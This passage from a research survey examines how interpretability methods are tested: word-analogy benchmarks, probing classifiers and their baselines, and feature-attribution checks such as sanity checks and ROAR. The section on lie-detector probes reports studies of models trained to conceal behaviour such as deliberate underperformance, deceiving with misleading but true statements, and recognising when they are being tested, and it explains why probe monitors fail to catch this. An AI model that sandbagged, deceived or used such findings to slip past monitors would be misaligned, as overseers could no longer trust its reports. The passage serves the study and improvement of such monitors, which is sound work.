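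In the OLMo models, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together in the training text. Linear formulas worked consistently once the average count passed about 1,000 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4,000 in the smaller one. For stars and their constellations, which occurred together about 21 times on average, the larger model answered 84% of questions correctly, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. As with LRCos, the model had information that the simple geometric method didn't capture.

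This does not necessarily conflict with the experiment in which analogies survived the deletion of their own pairs. Merullo and colleagues compared different relations rather than deleting anything, and relations whose words often occur together probably differ in other ways, such as how well known the subjects are. Merullo and colleagues also used a whole matrix for each relation, which is more flexible than a single offset. The models date from 2021 to 2024, and the thresholds may well be different in larger ones.

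Researchers still use both kinds of analogy test, and the two don't always agree. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, studied neural networks trained on recorded speech. In their example, adding the difference between the sounds [d] and [t] to [p] should give [b], because [d] and [b] use the vocal cords and the other two don't. Their main test counts an analogy as successful if the sum is more similar to [b] than a random other sound is, but less similar than another recording of [b]. On English recordings, the best layer of the network WavLM succeeded on 92% of analogies. MFCC and the mel spectrogram, two standard descriptions of the sound wave that involve no learning, succeeded on 19% and 0%.

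A random other sound is a weak baseline, however, since [p] and [d] may already resemble [b] more than most sounds do. The comparison with MFCC also depends on when each sound is cut out, because MFCC's success rate rose to 67% when the researchers did this before processing the sound. They therefore also measured pairing consistency, although this left only 36 of the 236 English analogy sets. This measure confirmed that offsets are more regular in the networks than in the sound-wave descriptions. But WavLM's best layer in the first test was at the very end of the network, while pairing consistency typically peaked in the middle layers. Choi and colleagues do not explain this disagreement.

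## Do tests of probing classifiers repeat these errors?

Tests of probes repeat the errors about similarity and easy categories quite closely, and the error about restricted answers more loosely. A probe can score well because certain words predict the label, much as the offset method could score well because two words were similar. Many probes also fail on statements, formats and kinds of lies unlike those in their training examples.

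### How a probe works

To test whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, a researcher collects statements labeled true or false, gives each one to the model and records the activations at one layer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these activations usually come from the end of the statement because information in such models only flows forward. The activations at "The" in "The earth is round" contain nothing about the rest of the sentence.

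The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from the activations h, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + c)

where the probe learns w and c, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

The probe is scored on examples left out of its training, usually by accuracy or by area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the measure used in pairing consistency. Here AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards.

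The offset method involves no training on the analogy questions, whereas a probe may train on thousands of labeled examples. The probe can therefore also succeed by learning the task itself from whatever information about the input is in the activations.

### Word identity and control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily a probe can give correct answers without the representation it is meant to detect. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can recognize the word can often get the tag right without any representation of grammar.

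For their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

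| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Shrinking it to 10 units lowered its score on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

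The control task resembles Linzen's ONLY-B baseline, since both estimate what a method can achieve without the claimed structure. But ONLY-B answers the same questions as the offset method, while the control task's answers differ from the real task's. The 92.8% shows that the MLP could have memorized the words on the real task, not that it did. Selectivity therefore measures how impressive a probe's accuracy is, but it isn't the part of that accuracy due to grammar.

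Other researchers have criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single tag in the control task. The best possible model for the task is therefore a pure memorizer, unlike for natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a language model for linguistic labels. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite.

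Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. In one version of this idea, a probe predicts each label yᵢ after training only on earlier examples, and the total cost in bits is

codelength = −Σᵢ log₂ P(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Before the probe learns anything, each of the 45 tags takes about 5.5 bits to encode. A tag the probe predicts with 90% confidence takes 0.15 bits. Two probes may both reach 97% accuracy, but one that has to memorize every word separately will take longer to get there and have a longer code. Voita and Titov argue that code length, unlike accuracy, doesn't require researchers to tune the size of the probe.

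Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to other surface cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), 50 probes predicted whether activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes did better than their shuffled counterparts. The average advantage in AUROC was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

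### Probes on untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a version of ELMo that kept its word vectors but had random weights in the layers that process context. A linear probe on this network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% for its second. Training those layers therefore added less than one point of accuracy.

The second layer may still have learned something about grammar. Its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the untrained version, so word identity was harder to recover from it and the probe probably used something else. The trained layers also had a clearer lead on the grammatical-dependency task, with 89.7% and 84.5% against 79.9% for the untrained version.

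*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with 100 randomly initialized copies of each model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for part-of-speech tags did significantly better than those on the random copies only in BERT's middle layers.

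In the paper's remaining experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's internal representations. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the trained layers added some information about location, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

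This closely matches the similarity error. In both cases the score was well above chance, but a system without the claimed structure got most of that score.

### What a text-only classifier can do

For newer models, researchers often compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text. The usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common everywhere. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both such a classifier and the policy of always guessing the most common label. The paper reports the margin

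probe's best accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

This is a good rule, but using the probe's best layer favors the probe if researchers pick that layer using the test data. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing layers using the training data.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which trained probes to identify which of ten emotions a text described.

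| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the model's input embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6 |
| Best probe | 63.6 |

The best probe is 53.6 points better than guessing but only 9.0 points better than counting words. Shuffling the labels can expose a mistake in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training data, but it can't show that the words alone predict the labels, because shuffling breaks that link too.

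Probes outperform text-only classifiers by widely varying margins. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied responses that flatter users or agree with their mistakes. TF-IDF classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 on responses from Gemma 3 12B, and probes added only 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes added 0.03 to 0.08. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probing activations gave an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF.

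*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found a larger gap when predicting which unsafe texts a safety classifier had missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, probes caught between 29% and 81% of these texts, while text features caught between 7% and 56%. The probes led by at least 21.6 points in every combination.

When a probe beats the baseline by only a small margin, its success is weak evidence of anything beyond the wording. The model may still have the information. Sycophantic responses, for example, may be easy to recognize both from their wording and from the model's activations. A large margin can also be misleading if the baseline had too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF's AUROC for toxic text was 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

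The margin can also change as the model writes its reasoning. *Why2Speak* examined whether activations predict a model's decision to intervene in a situation. Probes did only modestly better than a text-only classifier before the model had written any reasoning, but much better afterwards. A researcher who saw only the early probes' accuracy might have concluded that the model had already decided, when the probes were mostly picking up predictable features of the prompt.

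### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found a failure that resembles the one on BATS. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, using true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell had compiled on topics such as animals, cities and companies. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, a sensible precaution against memorizing facts about one subject.

The probes got about 82% of scientific facts right. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained new probes on a larger set that included the original facts and negated statements about companies. These are the accuracies in percent.

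| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about 18% of the time, since it would be wrong on the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The first set of probes scored between these figures, so negation affected their answers, but not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

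Researchers made much the same error with probes as with the Google set, using a good score on a narrow range of examples to support a broader claim. But a probe, unlike the offset method, can be retrained on the cases it gets wrong. Researchers later added negated statements to the training data for truth probes, and then had to look for other cues the probes might be using.

### Instructions, personas and formats

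von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found several such cues. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, some as an ordinary assistant and some in the role of a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

In the original data, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score from the prompt alone. The researchers placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt and tested the probes again.

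They also built tests that separate truth from other cues. In one, the model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The response "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" follows the rule but is wrong. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
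| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes look about equally good with different prompts, but two of them do worse than guessing with the same prompt. The probe trained on answers to the same prompt performs almost the same in both cases, as expected. On the formatting test, however, it ranks the wrong answer as more truthful about 97% of the time, so it is apparently tracking whether the model followed instructions.

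The new probe's training data included questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, so following instructions no longer went together with telling the truth. Its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the character prompts is better evidence, because its training data had no such characters. But other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for separate cues but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

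The low scores also depend partly on the definition of a lie. A probe that tracked what the character believes would score badly here, even though it detected something about the model's state.

Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar problem. They are meant to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test or as ordinary use, which matters because a model that recognizes tests might behave differently in them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared such probes with random directions and with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, but those baselines would not necessarily detect other cues, such as a multiple-choice layout.

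*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested this cue directly. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A probe trained on examples in which the format was unrelated to the context made this error on 7.2% of them, and it recognized all of the evaluations written in a casual style.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took a similar precaution, building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic, and then tested the probe on four other datasets. The prompts in a pair still differ in wording, since one may mention a benchmark or test outright. Matching the format can't rule out that the probe responds to those words, but a text-only baseline could show how much they contribute.

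### Labels that leave things out

A truth probe has to classify every statement as true or false, and its score can't show whether a third category would have fitted better. This is only loosely similar to candidate exclusion, which raised the analogy score by removing wrong answers that the offset method would otherwise have given. Two-way labels don't remove an answer in this way.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) address this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* with a probe that can also output "neither". Berger (2026) raises a different problem in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Some models he tested could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe would mark these statements as true, so a researcher who equated deception with falsehood would miss the deception.

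A single "deceptive" label may also cover several different things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and tested every probe on every type. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe trained for that type ranked among the top three, compared with about three types if the rankings were random. For 12 types, it beat a general deception probe. The types therefore seem to differ somewhat in the models' activations, though the probes don't separate them cleanly.

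### Othello and the opposite error

Badly chosen labels can also make a probe miss a representation that is there. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called OthelloGPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. MLP probes could recover the color of the disc on each square from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly.

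In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed each disc's label from its color, black or white, to whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Method | Accuracy across layers (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a random network | 34 to 37 |
| Most likely color for each square and move number | 62 |
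| Linear probe, black or white | 62 to 75 |
| MLP probe, black or white | 63 to 99 |
| Linear probe, mine or yours | 91 to 99.6 |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black when t · m = 1 and white when t · m = −1. Now suppose the network represents t and m as separate directions, so that a linear probe can compute only

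f(t, m) = αt + βm + c

The scores for the two black cases sum to f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) = 2c, and the scores for the two white cases sum to f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1) = 2c. Classifying all four correctly would require positive scores for both black cases and negative scores for both white cases, which is impossible because the sums are equal. An MLP can recover the color because it can multiply t by m.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies with the new labels. It also explains that these labels suit the network because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are one's own. Nanda and colleagues then used the probe's directions to change the ownership of a disc in the network's activations. Measured against the altered board, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change.

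A researcher who had probed only for "black or white" could have wrongly concluded that the board was not linearly represented. The low scores on BATS could lead to a similar mistake.

The table also shows that a random network isn't always the hardest baseline to beat. Guessing the most likely color for each square was about 25 points better than a probe on random weights. The black-or-white probe at the first layer did only slightly better than that guess.

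### Information the model doesn't use

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. The researchers then trained probes to identify the tense of new sentences.

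In the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.4% after training on mixed tenses and 82.2% after training only on the past tense. Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When the vectors started out random instead, the probe scored 60.1% on the same type of network, where guessing would score 50%. Further experiments showed that networks could retain a property even when it was random noise for their task.

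In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly by removing a property and watching for a change in behavior. If w is the direction a linear probe has found, scaled to length one, they can remove it from the activations h by computing

h′ = h − (w · h) w

"Amnesic Probing" trains a linear probe to predict a property from a model's representations, then removes the directions the probe uses. It repeats this with new probes until no linear probe can recover the property, and then checks whether the model predicts words less well. A property's probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether removing it affected the predictions.

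The analogy test has no exact equivalent of this problem. Word vectors don't produce any output, so the claim about them was only that they contain a direction. A language model computes its output from its activations, so a probe's success can lead researchers to the stronger claim that the model uses the information the probe found.

### Is decodability enough for a monitor?

A researcher who wants to catch dangerous behavior may not care whether the model uses the information a probe finds, because a probe that warns reliably is useful even if it detects a side effect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) calls this the "weak hope" for lie detectors and contrasts it with the "strong hope" of establishing what a model believes. Like the defense of excluding the question's own words, this argument justifies a practical tool but not a claim about what a model represents.

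Some evidence supports the weaker aim. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets. The probes clearly beat a classifier based on word statistics. Combining a probe with a language model that reads the text often worked better than either alone.

But a monitor has to keep working when the situation changes. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, first tested detectors on models whose prompts led them to lie. They then trained 13 models to conceal a behavior, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed knowledge of the behavior. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores about 0.50.

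| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracy of the probe on the model's response falls almost to chance, but its AUROC is still 0.75. The probe still tends to score lies higher than honest answers, but the alarm threshold is no longer in the right place to separate them. The researchers set it so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger an alarm.

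A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden behavior.

The way a threshold was set had also affected an earlier result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of average scores for whole responses. Correcting this lowered the figure to 73.2%.

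The labels may also be unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check one set of responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the checker's judgments contradicted 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers. Some of these mismatches may be the checker's mistakes, but label errors on that scale would make any detector's score hard to interpret.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests whether a probe transfers. It excludes from the test set every statement the probe saw in training, then also scores the same probe on kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. A probe that does well on new statements but fails on new kinds of lie may still be useful as a monitor, but only against the kinds of lie its developers thought to include.

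## Do tests of feature attribution repeat these errors?

Tests of feature attribution repeat the error about similarity almost exactly. Some maps that seemed to explain a trained image network looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. The scoring rules also affect the results, as candidate exclusion did in the analogy benchmarks, but they can make a good method look bad as well as make a bad one look good.

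Attributions are harder to check than analogies in one respect, because nobody has a list of what a network relied on, whereas the Google set came with a list of right answers. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone with such a list for a network would not need to estimate importance.

### Gradients and removals

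A gradient method measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. A removal method replaces an input with a neutral value, such as zero, and measures how far the output falls. The two can disagree even on very simple models. The invented models below each have two inputs.

| Model and input | Output | Gradient | Removal | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ at (1, 4) | 4 | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
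| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first model, a unit of x₁ matters four times as much as a unit of x₂, but x₂ is four times as large. Each method is right, but for a different question. In the second model, the inputs could stand for the words "dull" and "boring" in a film review, either of which is enough for a negative verdict. Removing just one of them doesn't change the output, so both methods give each word a score of zero.

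Integrated Gradients was designed for this problem. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of input j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

In the second model, the output rises over the first half of the line and then stays flat, so the average gradient is 0.5. SHAP, a popular removal method, gives the same answer. It averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, and here the word added first gets 1 and the other gets 0. Both methods are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output.

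### Looking right and agreeing with people

Researchers usually display attributions for images as a saliency map, with important pixels brighter. They have often judged a map by whether it looks sensible or matches what people marked as important. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can mislead. A doctor may detect a cancer from medical signs while a network detects it from a watermark that one hospital adds to its X-rays. A correct map would then highlight the watermark instead of the signs the doctor used.

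Position can also inflate the agreement. In a pointing test, researchers check whether the brightest point of a map falls on an object that people have outlined. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, tend to contain a single centered object. A map that always shows the same blob in the middle will therefore usually hit the object, even though it uses neither the network nor the picture. If an object covers a third of the picture, including the center, the blob always hits it and a random point hits it a third of the time. A random point is therefore too weak a baseline, as guessing was for the analogy test.

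### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, until the whole network was random after 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

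Maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps barely changed for Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, or for a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once. Whether Integrated Gradients passed depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores.

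In another test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a zero looks like, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. In an even patch of sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. It changes only at edges. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a further problem, because a picture's outline remains visible even when each pixel is multiplied by a random number.

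The outline of a bird is in the picture regardless of what the network has learned, just as "dogs" is close to "dog" regardless of the plural offset.

### Disputes over the random-weight test

Yona and Greenfeld object that the choice of images can decide the outcome. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for the trained network and also natural for a random one. The two maps would then look alike even if the attribution method were perfect.

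They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from what a random network produces. In one, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for a network trained on this task and both pictures for a random network. Guided Backprop did as well as the plain gradient, although it had failed the 2018 test.

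This counters the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the network altogether, but the evidence consists mainly of example maps from a few tasks. It also doesn't make the maps from the original tasks more informative. If maps from a trained network and a random one look alike on someone's own pictures, they give that person no evidence about what the trained network learned. The defense that related words should be similar has the same weakness.

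Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize the use of the test to rank methods. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score, since its maps would never resemble each other. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

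A faithful map also shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, the output can't depend on the grass, so the grass should still get a low score. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, its output scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a correct map would also remain similar.

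Binder and colleagues also ranked methods by replacing the highest-scoring patches of a picture with blurred copies and measuring how much the prediction fell. Guided Backprop did clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, though it had ranked below both in the random-weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Binder and some of his co-authors had helped to invent, also did well.

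Both replies accept the principle behind the 2018 test, that a map meant to explain a network must depend on the network. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. A method fails if it gives the same map for a fully random network as for the trained one, on a task where the correct maps should differ. But among methods that pass, a larger change in the map doesn't mean the method is better.

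### Deleting the important pixels

Deletion tests don't require a correct map for comparison. A researcher removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how much the network's predictions worsen. But a picture full of gray holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the holes themselves may make the predictions worse. Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures.

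| Test pictures and network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures, original network | 76.68 |
| 90% of pixels removed, original network | 0.5 |
| 90% of pixels removed, new network trained on such pictures | 63.53 |

Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there. The original network failed because the pictures were unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. If the removed pixels mattered, accuracy should drop sharply. They ran the test on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. As baselines, they used a random ranking of pixels and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network being explained.

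The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. They didn't beat the edge filter either, though all three had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates, VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad, did far better than both baselines.

These baselines are an exact parallel to Linzen's, because they go through the same test under the same rules as the real methods.

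However, ROAR measures what a new network could learn from the remaining pixels, while an attribution is a claim about what the original network used. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a network relies only on feature x₁, but another feature, x₂, predicts the label equally well. After x₁ is removed, a new network can learn to use x₂ and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution would fail ROAR. Testing without retraining has a similar problem when either of two features is enough, as in the film review above, because removing only one of them has no effect.

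### The shape of the hole

Retraining creates a further problem, because the new network can learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. When a good attribution method marks the object and the test removes it, the hole is on the same side as the object was, so a new network can still answer correctly.

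To see how much this matters on real pictures, they trained a network on only the shapes of the removed regions, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy when one version of Integrated Gradients chose the regions. A network given the full pictures reached 85%.

This may also partly explain why the plain methods did worse than random in ROAR. Unlike randomly placed holes, holes that follow an object's outline contain information about the class, which keeps the new network's accuracy up.

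The direction of the error depends on the order of removal. A hole that reveals the class helps keep accuracy high. This lowers a method's score when the test removes the most important pixels first, because accuracy should then fall quickly, and raises it when the test removes the least important pixels first, because accuracy should then stay high. With the holes filled with a fixed gray value, one version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important pixels were removed first.

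Rong and colleagues made missing pixels harder to see by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little noise. Direct neighbors had a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. The table shows the rank correlation between different ways of running the test on eight attribution methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

| Rankings compared | Gray holes | Blended holes |
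|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings once the holes were blended, so the ROAD test leaves it out, which reduces computing time by about 99%. The agreement between rankings with and without retraining is encouraging, but both could still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the blurriness of an attribution map biases its scores in both ROAR and ROAD.

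*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by choosing the regions to remove without reference to the picture or its class, so their shapes can't reveal anything. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed regions.

This problem resembles candidate exclusion in that a detail of the scoring procedure supplied information that was wrongly counted for or against the method. But excluding the question's words could only raise a score on the Google set, while a revealing hole can raise or lower it. The effects on rankings are more alike. Excluding the question's words changed which size of GloVe vector scored best, and the way the holes are filled changes which attribution method scores best.

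### Planted cues

Without a list of right answers, researchers can plant a cue that a network has to use. Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They gave every photograph a random label, so that nothing in the original picture could predict it. Then they altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of the picture or changing its brightness.

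A network that labels more than 95% of new pictures correctly must be relying on the alteration. About 70 of the 100 networks they trained were that accurate. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region F, so the team measured

share inside F = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. SHAP did best of five methods, with 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. Random scores would put about 40% there, so SHAP gained 29 of the 60 points available. Its success also depended strongly on the kind of alteration, and it was better at detecting conspicuous watermarks than faint ones. That is unfortunate, because people need help mostly with the cues they would otherwise overlook.

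They applied the same idea to beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. A network that used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight, classified over 97% of reviews correctly. If these weights showed what the network relied on, nearly all the weight would be on the articles. The articles received 8.6% of the weight and made up 7.9% of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the weight.

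Not every method failed. Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, picked out the articles almost perfectly in most settings. They did worse when the reviews also contained articles unrelated to the label.

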